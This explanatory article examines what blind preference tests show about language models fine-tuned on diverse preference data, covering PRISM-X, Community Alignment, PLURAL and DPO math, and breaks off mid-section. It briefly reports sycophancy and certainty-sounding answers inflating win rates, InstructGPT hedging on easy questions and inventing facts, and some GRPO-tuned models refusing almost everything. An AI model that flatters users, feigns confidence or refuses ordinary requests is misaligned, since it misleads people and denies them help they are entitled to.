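# Blind human preference tests of models fine-tuned on diverse preference data, and what a win establishes

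## What a blind preference test asks

In a blind preference test, people compare answers from two or more language models without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one they like best. Researchers have used these tests to judge models that were fine-tuned on the choices of people from many countries and backgrounds, hoping that this training would make the models suit more people around the world than their predecessors did.

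In each trial of *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a person types a prompt, reads four answers shown side by side under labels such as "Model A", and picks a favourite. One answer comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and another comes from the same model after further training on the recorded preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. The other two come from versions that tailor their answers to the individual. The participants had supplied some of the recorded preferences two years before. Over the 1,984 trials in which all four models worked, they picked the further-trained model 28.5% of the time and plain Llama 22.0% of the time, compared with the 25% each would get if people picked at random.

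The base model in this test is plain Llama, as it was before the training being tested. The word "base" can mislead, because Meta had already trained the model on generic preferences. The test therefore compares a model that has had some preference training with one that has had more.

What has the further-trained model won, exactly? People who report such a result may use it to support any of four claims:

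1. These raters, on these prompts, chose this model more often than its rival.
2. People in general would choose it.
3. The diversity of the training data caused the choice.
4. The model serves its users well.

The count of picks directly supports only a claim about these raters, and only if luck is ruled out. Extending that claim to people in general requires raters who resemble them and prompts like the ones people really type.

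To show that the diversity of the data caused an improvement, a test must compare the model with one trained the same way on the same amount of preference data from a narrower group. Beating the base model shows only that the extra training had some effect, and the same training on the choices of 1,500 people from Ohio might have worked just as well.

Showing that a model serves users requires measuring something other than which response people pick, such as whether the answer was correct, whether it helped the user make a better decision, and whether the user would still be glad of it a month later.

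Blinding only keeps raters from rewarding or punishing a brand name. An answer's length, warmth and apparent confidence can still sway them.

### From recorded choices to a tuned model

The further training starts from a preference dataset, which contains prompts, candidate answers and records of which answer someone preferred. The people who make these choices are called annotators, and the people who judge the finished model are called raters. For example, an annotator might ask whether to lend money to a cousin. One candidate answer is about family duty and how to agree on terms. The other is advice never to mix money and family. If the annotator picks the first, the dataset gains a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice, or any answer the annotator would have liked better but never saw.

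A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Preference fine-tuning uses these records to adjust the model's weights so that chosen answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Engineers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

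Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, is the one that Kirk and colleagues applied to the pooled preferences of all their annotators. It begins with an old assumption about choice, the Bradley–Terry model: every answer has a hidden score, and the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Next comes some algebra. If a model does as well as possible on the RLHF objective (high scores, minus the penalty for drift), then one can read the scores back off the model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the tuned model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that extra term, so it cancels when one subtracts. What remains is a loss, a number that training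 pushes down, with nothing in it but the two models' probabilities:

$$\text{Loss} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where} \quad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It looks worse than it is. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "lose").
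- $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over its records.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\theta$ stands for the weights, which training changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model.
- $g(y)$ is the ground that answer $y$ has gained since training began: the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.
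- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly the training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into something near 1.

In the cousin's loan example, suppose the base model gives the family-duty answer, which the annotator chose, with probability 0.30, and the never-lend answer with probability 0.40. These invented numbers are far larger than the probability of any particular paragraph of text, but their size doesn't matter because the formula uses only ratios. Before training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693.

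Suppose training then moves the two probabilities to 0.45 and 0.20. The fraction is now 1.5 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one. The difference between their logarithms is $\log 3$, about 1.10. With $\beta$ at 1, $\sigma(1.10)$ is 0.75, and the loss drops to 0.288. The loss on a pair falls whenever the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's.

With $\beta$ at 0.1 instead of 1, the same shift in probabilities lowers the loss only to 0.640. Lowering it to 0.288 would require the chosen answer to gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 59,000 instead of 3. A small $\beta$ therefore allows and encourages the model to move far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each pair's influence on the model's parameters depends on how badly the model currently orders it. In the example with $\beta$ at 1, the weight on the pair falls from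 0.5 to 0.25 after the shift, so training concentrates on the choices that the model still gets wrong.

### Why the training and the test nearly coincide

The usual score in a blind comparison is the win rate: the share of head-to-head comparisons in which raters choose one model's answer. Participants in PRISM-X chose among four answers, but among the trials that went to either the pooled-data model or plain Llama, the pooled-data model took about 56%. Written out for two models, the win rate is

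$$\text{Win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \text{rival}}\left[\,P(\text{rater prefers } y \text{ to } y' \mid x)\,\right]$$

A blind preference test estimates the probability that a rater prefers one model's answer to another's, averaged over many prompts and sampled answers. The result depends on the prompts, the rival model and the raters, so it can change even when the model being tested stays the same. It also depends on the question raters are asked. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) asked raters which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, so a rater could vote for an answer that they personally disliked.

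The win rate is popular for a good mathematical reason. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for any score of a model. The score must rise when people become more likely to prefer the model's answer, and it must weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only a win rate, possibly with the preference probabilities rescaled, meets both conditions. The proof covers evaluations that use only preference data, and it doesn't show that evaluations should be limited to such data.

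DPO's loss is closely related to the win rate, but Zhang and Ranganath explain that the two can diverge because the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, while the win rate depends on everything the model might write. The loan example shows this if we add a third answer, a rambling one that no annotator saw and that everybody would rank last. We assume that raters always prefer the family-duty answer to the never-lend answer and that identical answers split the vote, and we keep $\beta$ at 1.

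| | Family-duty answer (chosen) | Never-lend answer (rejected) | Rambling answer (not in the data) | DPO loss | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 50% |
| A useful update | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.288 | 53.5% |
| A harmful update | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.223 | 34.6% |

The harmful update has the lowest loss of the three. It made the chosen answer less likely, but the loss still fell because the rejected answer became even less likely. The probability that both answers lost went to rambling. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a model by win rate rather than loss. That is sensible, though it brings training even closer to the final preference test.

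The training and the test measure nearly the same thing. DPO reduces a loss computed from people's choices between answers, and the test counts choices of the same kind. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, calling it "unsurprising" that preference-tuned models are preferred.

A win is still evidence that the training generalised from old choices to new ones. The raters in PRISM-X wrote new prompts two years later and judged answers that had not existed when the training data was collected, so memorising the old pairs would have helped the model very little. Preference training can also fail. Zhang and Ranganath ran many variants of RLHF on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a second model in place of human raters. In one setting, the trained model beat its own starting point only 33.8% of the time.

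A win in a blind preference test is weak independent evidence of quality, because whatever biased the annotators' choices will probably bias the raters' choices in the same direction. Suppose annotators can't check a claim about drug interactions and favor whichever answer sounds more certain. Training on their choices makes certain-sounding answers more common. Raters who can't check the claim either then pick those answers, and the win rate rises with no gain in accuracy. Sycophancy could raise the win rate in the same way. Kirk and colleagues define it as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement, and many people like at least the first two.

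*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT tended to hedge on easy questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. If those annotators then rated the model by the same instructions, they would be badly placed to catch the fault. Asking something other than which answer raters prefer has a better chance of exposing faults. Ouyang and colleagues also measured an aspect of quality that a preference score can't, which was how often answers made up facts on tasks where the source text contained everything needed. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, against 41% for its predecessor,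 GPT-3.

### How human choice became the yardstick

InstructGPT did much to establish human comparison as a way to evaluate general-purpose assistants. Earlier researchers had trained models on human preferences to write better summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to instructions of all kinds and used annotators' preferences as their main metric. The annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, and people who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the team had hired only about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called the group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the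 models. Agarwal and colleagues argue that preference data in general has come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking populations and has fitted models to a small part of humanity. To address this, researchers have built datasets that cover more populations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced one that Kirk and colleagues later trained on. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, which covers five countries. Another dataset, PLURAL, turns survey answers from 20 countries into synthetic preference records.

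These datasets are part of a wider effort, called pluralistic alignment, to build AI systems that can serve people whose values differ and sometimes conflict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. A model may present the whole range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population would.

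## How diverse preference datasets are built and used to train models

A preference dataset can be diverse in its annotators, its prompts, its candidate answers or the values behind the choices, and diversity in one doesn't guarantee diversity in the others. PRISM focused mainly on annotators, recruiting widely and letting everyone write their own prompts. Community Alignment focused on making the candidate answers differ. PLURAL started from values that people had reported in surveys, and language models wrote everything else.

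| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 3,603 people in five countries | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries |
| Who wrote the prompts | The annotators | The annotators, and a language model | Language models |
| Where the answers came from | 21 models of 2023 | One model, mostly told to vary its answers | Three models |
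| Who picked the preferred answer | The annotators | The annotators | Language models, from survey answers |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000 |

### Recruiting different people

Kirk and colleagues recruited the annotators for PRISM through Prolific, a site for paid studies. They took 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies to cover the rest of the world. Annotators first filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Each then typed a prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two new answers at every turn. The team told all the models to keep answers under 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

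The team asked annotators to talk about anything they liked, something tied to their values, or something controversial where they lived. This made the prompts varied too, but only one annotator judged each prompt. If someone in Chile and someone in Poland chose different sorts of answer, the reason could be the people or the prompts.

PRISM's 75 countries are also unevenly represented. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the United States and the United Kingdom supplied over 40% of the participants, which leaves an average of about a dozen people for each of the other countries. Nine participants are from India, nine are from Japan, and one each is from Brazil and Malaysia. Over 65% of the participants are white, and 99% of the comparisons are in English.

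Community Alignment covers fewer countries than PRISM, but in more depth. Its annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of their comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt.

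Zhang and colleagues report that they tried and failed to recruit annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI. The instructions were in English, so every annotator needed to know some. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, about three quarters were under 35 and over 80% had finished a post-secondary degree. People over 55 struggled so much with the software that they needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it on education.

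### Different people choosing between similar answers

Recruiting diverse annotators does little if they all have to choose between near-identical answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, an annotator who wanted a religious one will still pick one, perhaps for its tone, and the data won't show what they wanted.

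To examine how alike the candidates are in practice, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in each of the same five countries through the polling firm YouGov. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and showed each participant 20 of them, with four short answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger relative of the model in PRISM-X. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one in between.

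Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy and tolerance). A participant's position on a scale was the average of their choices.

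In all five countries, people's scores were spread across both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each answer with the balanced answer. In English, almost every model scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the scales. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range.

That 41% shouldn't be given much weight, because the human scores leave out every occasion when someone picked Llama's default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so it evidently suited many people reasonably well. Without those picks, a typical American's position on each scale rests on about three choices, so some of the spread in the human scores must be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues included the default picks, the human scores moved towards self-expression, though many people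 in every country stayed on the survival side.

The survey also found that the spread of scores looked much the same in all five countries. On everyday prompts such as wedding toasts, people differed a great deal from their compatriots, but you could tell little from someone's country about where they stood on the two scales. Recruiting from more countries may therefore add less variety than one would expect, at least for prompts of this kind.

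The sets of candidate answers show this sameness more directly. Dataset builders usually draw several answers independently from one or more models, with some randomness in the choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the randomness didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the values. For example, GPT-4o gave four versions of "of course, what's on your mind?" to a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat.

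Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which is meant to make one kind of answer less likely once the set already contains one like it. In practice, they use a single instruction to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. The procrastinator now got advice to try the task for five minutes in one answer and the view that slowing down has its own value in another.

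Does this make a difference to the trained model? Zhang and colleagues took the PRISM prompts and built three datasets that differed only in where the candidates came from. They had GPT-4o choose whichever answer leaned most towards a given value, trained models on those choices, and then had GPT-4o compare each trained model with its original. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, the base model in PRISM-X, after it had learned to imitate the chosen answers and then gone through DPO:

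| Value that training aimed for | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

One model instructed to vary its answers did much better than 21 models sampled independently. Zhang and colleagues describe a rise from near chance to around 70–90% across all their fine-tuning methods, though the individual results with varied candidates range from 55% to 96%.

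But no person judged any of these wins. The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the tuned models, in both cases by picking the answer that showed more of a given value. A win rate of 81% for traditional values means that GPT-4o usually rated the tuned model's answers as more traditional. It doesn't show whether people would like those answers better, and Zhang and colleagues report no test in which people compared the tuned models. They argue that the judge's own mistakes don't matter much, because they were testing whether a dataset lets a model learn a judge's preferences at all. That argument seems right for the claim about candidates.

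The experiment also discarded the choices PRISM's annotators made, so it can't show that those choices were worthless, and people in PRISM-X did prefer the model trained on them. However, if PRISM's candidate responses rarely differed on these values, people probably preferred the model for other reasons.

Community Alignment applies the remedy with human annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, they saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. They also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

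### Writing preferences from survey answers

Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey instead of recruiting annotators. The survey holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries, collected from nationally representative samples. From each of 20 countries, they drew 100 respondents, matched to the population on sex, age and education. They kept only the questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing and dropped those about facts and personal habits, which left 41 of the 59 groups of questions.

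For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and survey answers and wrote five triplets, each a prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. In one of them, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it. A further step turned the terse drafts into longer answers of the kind an assistant would give. (Two thousand people, 41 groups and five triplets make 410,000, which falls somewhat short of the stated total of about 500,000.)

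This solves the problem of similar candidates, because the two answers in a triplet must take contrasting positions. But the respondents never saw the answers. A model inferred which answer each person would prefer from what they had told a survey interviewer, and that inference may be wrong. For example, people who say they value obedience in children may still want a chatbot to take their daughter's side.

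Agarwal and colleagues checked the synthetic triplets for faithfulness to the survey. They read 50 random triplets and judged 98% consistent with the respondent's answers, though they found a few oddities, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% from the triplets, against 20% by chance, so the triplets preserved much of the difference between countries.

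The pipeline was faithful even to respondents' uncomfortable views. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the pipeline produced answers that argued for that view. Agarwal and colleagues did this on purpose and leave it to others to decide what to do with such preferences.

### One model for everyone, for each person or for each country

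The simplest way to train on diverse preference data is to pool every record and run ordinary DPO, which ignores who made each choice. Kirk and colleagues note that pooling still preserves some differences between people, because different people tend to ask different things. If religious users ask more often about prayer, a pooled model can learn how they like such questions answered without knowing who is asking. DPO also discards the size of each preference. PRISM's annotators scored responses on a 100-point scale, but DPO uses only the order, so 90 against 88 counts the same as 90 against 10.

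The personalised model in PRISM-X was trained on the same data with P-DPO, a method that learns a representation of each annotator. The model has a bank of shared components, and each person's weights set how much of each component to mix in. The mixture forms ten artificial "words", which are placed before the person's prompt. Each is a list of numbers like those the model uses to represent real words, but it doesn't correspond to readable text. Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together.

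The loss on each record has two parts:

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha\,\ell(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(u_0), \qquad \ell(u) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_u(y_w) - g_u(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $u$ is the annotator who made the choice, and $g_u(y)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ has become since training began, when $u$'s artificial words precede the prompt. So $\ell(u)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a model that receives the user's identity as input. $u_0$ is a generic user whose representation is trained on everyone's records, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the user-specific and generic losses.

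Suppose Ana and Ben both ask about lending money to a cousin. Ana picks the answer about family duty, and Ben picks the one that advises never lending. In pooled DPO, their records push the same probabilities in opposite directions. The average loss is lowest when training favours neither answer, so it stays at 0.693, its starting value.

P-DPO can fit both users' preferences. With Ana's words in front of the prompt, the model can shift towards family duty by a factor of 3, and with Ben's it can shift as far the other way. If $\beta$ is 1, the personal part of the loss falls to 0.288 for both of them. The generic part stays at 0.693, since an unknown user might side with either. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.490. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would train only the personal representations and leave the model with nothing useful for an unknown user, while setting it to 0 would ignore who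 was choosing.

In PRISM, though, Ana and Ben would not have judged the same prompt. The model has to infer Ana's tastes from her own few conversations, which provide only 19 comparisons. Sharing the components between users helps because each person then adds only a short list of weights to learn. But it may not help enough, since Kirk and colleagues found only a marginal gain over the pooled model.

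The remaining model in PRISM-X had no further training. Its prompt described the user. For some participants, the description gave only demographic facts, and for others it also included GPT-4o's summary of what they had said and chosen in PRISM.

Agarwal and colleagues adapted models to countries, rather than to individuals or the whole world. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using 17,000 to 19,000 triplets from that country alone. Everyone in India would get the same model, whatever their personal beliefs. The five models also differed from each other much less than the five countries do.

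Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the source of the preferences matters, which a comparison with the base model alone can't show. They trained one model on 5,000 Indian triplets from PLURAL and another on 5,000 triplets made by the same pipeline from invented Indian personas instead of survey answers. They then used a language model to score how far each model's answers lay from India's profile in GLOBE, an older study of cultural values among managers in 62 societies. Training on the triplets built from personas cut the error by 7.0% relative to the base model, and training on those built from survey answers cut it by 18.1%. With the same amount of data and the same method, the source of the preferences made a difference, at least for one country and by one automated measure.

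### Whose feedback, and what happens to it

The same kind of control is possible with real annotators. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, all to prompts about gender, so differences between groups couldn't come from different topics. The raters scored each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

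The researchers then trained separate versions of each of seven base models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White instead of Black participants' ratings, raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points.

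The experiment shows that the group supplying the feedback changes the model, but not whose feedback is better. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the same answers than liberal and White participants had, so they were working with a different idea of it. GPT-4o-mini may simply have scored the answers by a standard closer to that of the liberal and White participants. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't settle whether Black participants would have found the model trained on their own ratings less emotionally aware.

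Some technical choices changed it more. When raters disagreed about an answer, Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling it:

| What the training data kept | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rating, in effect at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all gives roughly three times as many records as a majority vote, while requiring unanimity discards around 85% of the answers. The result for averaging is more informative, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping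 every rating. An average shifts slightly toward a dissenting rating that a majority vote would discard, and that shift seems to have helped considerably.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and training on two-point ratings reduced it by 0.198. But the researchers made the two-point version by deleting every neutral rating, so it also contained less data.

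The choice of training algorithm made a large difference. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from the ones that score above the group's average. When the aim was to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO's advantage may not hold elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO roughly matched DPO for traditional and survival values but did worse for the other two. GRPO was also sensitive to its settings, and when these were loose, some of the models ended up answering "no" to almost everything.

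Changing which group supplied the feedback shifted the scores of Ali and colleagues' models on the target measure by 0.035 to 0.049. Replacing a majority vote with an average shifted toxicity by 0.071, and replacing GRPO with DPO shifted it by 0.139.

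## How choices are analysed and what the studies found

In PRISM-X, people chose among opening answers from four models. They picked the personalised model's answer in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5%, plain Llama's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. It would be more useful to know how often the pooled model would beat plain Llama if people saw only those two, but nobody ran that test. Estimating this from the four-way choices requires an assumption about how people choose.

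### From four options to two

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of hidden scores, which also underlies DPO. The arithmetic is easier with strengths, where a competitor's strength $\lambda$ is $e$ raised to the power of its score:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

A model three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Only the ratio of their strengths matters, so analysts can set one model's strength to 1 and measure the others against it.

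The conditional logit extends this to any number of options. The chance that someone picks a model is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on offer:

$$P(i \text{ chosen}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4}$$

If the analysis includes nothing but the four models, the strengths that fit best are simply in proportion to the models' shares of the picks. With plain Llama at 1, the pooled model has a strength of 28.5/22.0, or 1.30. The personalised model comes out at 1.45 and the prompted model at 0.80. Putting two of the shares into the two-way formula gives the pooled model's head-to-head rate against plain Llama:

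$$\frac{28.5}{28.5 + 22.0} = \frac{28.5}{50.5} \approx 56\%$$

Kirk and colleagues report this result as an odds ratio of 1.31. In a conditional logit, the odds ratio is the ratio of two strengths, so it converts directly into a head-to-head rate of 1.31/2.31, or 56.7%, which is about 57 votes to 43. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.16 to 1.48, or a head-to-head rate of between 54% and 60%.

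The difference between 1.30 and 1.31 comes from technical failures. In about 6.7% of conversations, a model failed to produce an answer at some point, usually because no processor was free, and the pooled model failed most often. The percentages above leave out trials with failures. The odds ratio of 1.31 is based on nearly all the trials, with a term in the equation to account for a failed opening answer. Kirk and colleagues tried six ways of handling the failures, and the pooled model's odds ratio ranged from 1.22 to 1.31. It was significantly above 1 every time, meaning that a gap that large would be rare if people had no preference.

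The formula for converting four-way picks into two-way votes assumes that adding or removing an option never changes the ratio between two others. This can fail when two options are very similar. The pooled and personalised models started from the same Llama and were trained on the same data, so their answers may often be alike. If the only options had been the pooled model and plain Llama, everyone who picked the personalised model might have chosen the pooled one, and everyone who picked the prompted model might have chosen plain Llama. The pooled model would then have won 60% of the votes instead of 56%. We can't determine from the four-way picks which figure is right.

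Full rankings contain more information. After talking with all four models for at least two minutes, participants put them in order from best to worst. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of conditional logit choices. A person picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+\lambda_C+\lambda_D} \times \frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_B+\lambda_C+\lambda_D} \times \frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda_C+\lambda_D}$$

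Kirk and colleagues fitted this to the trials without failures. They scaled the strengths to add up to 1, so that each is also the model's chance of coming first: 0.31 for the personalised model, 0.30 for the pooled model, 0.22 for plain Llama and 0.17 for the prompted model. The most likely ranking has them in that order, and its probability is

$$0.31 \times \frac{0.30}{0.69} \times \frac{0.22}{0.39} \approx 7.6\%$$

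There are 24 possible rankings, so random ordering would produce this one 4.2% of the time. The exact reverse should still appear in about 2.2% of trials. The average order is quite clear, but it doesn't predict any one person's ranking well.

On these estimates, the pooled model beats plain Llama in 58% of head-to-heads, with an interval from 56% to 60%. Counting only first places, on trials without failures, gives an odds ratio of 1.58, or a head-to-head rate of 61%. If Plackett–Luce described people perfectly, the two methods would agree apart from chance. They may differ because people take less care over third and fourth place than over first, or because the pooled model divides opinion and comes last more often than Plackett–Luce would predict from its first places. Kirk and colleagues say that the different methods lead to the same conclusions. The methods do agree on the order of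 the models, but less closely on the size of the lead.

### Why a thousand judgements may be worth two hundred

Ten judgements from one person provide less evidence than one judgement each from ten people. Someone who likes warm answers will tend to favour the warmer model, so we can partly predict their later votes from the first few. An analysis that treats all the votes as independent evidence will understate the uncertainty in its results.

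The standard correction uses the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which measures how alike one person's judgements are compared with those of different people. At 0, a person's judgements resemble each other no more than they resemble a stranger's. At 1, each person gives the same verdict every time. If each person makes $m$ judgements, the design effect is

$$\text{Design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

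Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

In the main comparison in PLURAL, 104 raters made 10 judgements each, for a total of 1,040. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1$, or 1.9, and the effective sample size is 547. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% then grows from 3.0 percentage points to 4.2.

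The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and raters aren't the only source of repetition. Agarwal and colleagues drew every rater's ten prompts from the same pool of 36, so each prompt received about 29 judgements. Some prompts will suit one model whoever is judging. If judgements of the same prompt also have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect becomes

$$1 + 9 \times 0.1 + 28 \times 0.1 = 4.7$$

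Allowing for shared prompts and repeated raters, the 1,040 judgements carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. The shared prompts account for more of this reduction, because each prompt received 29 judgements and each rater made only 10.

Agarwal and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed-effects logistic regression. It works on the log-odds scale, where 0 means an even chance, and splits the log-odds of choosing the tuned model into parts:

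$$\text{log-odds} = \mu + a_{\text{rater}} + b_{\text{prompt}} + c_{\text{country}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to choose the tuned model, and the other terms let that tendency vary by rater, prompt and country. The more the raters, prompts and countries differ, the less certain the estimate of $\mu$.

The published result shows how much that uncertainty grew. The overall preference for the tuned model over the base model was 0.66, with a $z$ of 4.26, so the estimate was 4.26 standard errors from an even split. The log-odds of 0.66 are 0.663, which makes the standard error about 0.156. A simple poll would reach that precision with only about 180 independent votes. This conversion is rough because the regression estimates the chance that a typical rater prefers the tuned model on a typical prompt, which is usually a little further from 50% than the raw share of votes. The result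 is still well clear of chance, but treating it as a poll of a thousand independent votes would greatly overstate its precision.

Clustering affected the opening choices in PRISM-X much less. Kirk and colleagues used standard errors that allow for several choices by the same person. The reported interval for the pooled model against plain Llama implies a standard error of about 0.062, almost exactly what treating every choice as independent would give. Each participant made only four opening choices, on four different kinds of topic, and wrote a new prompt for each. There is also little sign that participants kept favouring the same model. For picks of the prompted model, the intraclass correlation was 0.06, which gives a design effect of 1.18 with four choices per person.

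The correlations for participants' scores were much higher, at 0.23 for preference ratings and 0.62 for the prices people said they would pay. But these mostly reflect how people use the scales. Some participants gave high scores to everything, and some wouldn't pay much for any chatbot. Every participant judged all four models, so these habits largely cancel out when comparing the models. They would have mattered far more if each person had judged only one.

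### What PRISM-X was too small to settle

The personalised model had a slight edge over the pooled one in the opening choices. The difference in log-odds was 0.113, which makes the head-to-head rate

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.113}} \approx 52.8\%$$

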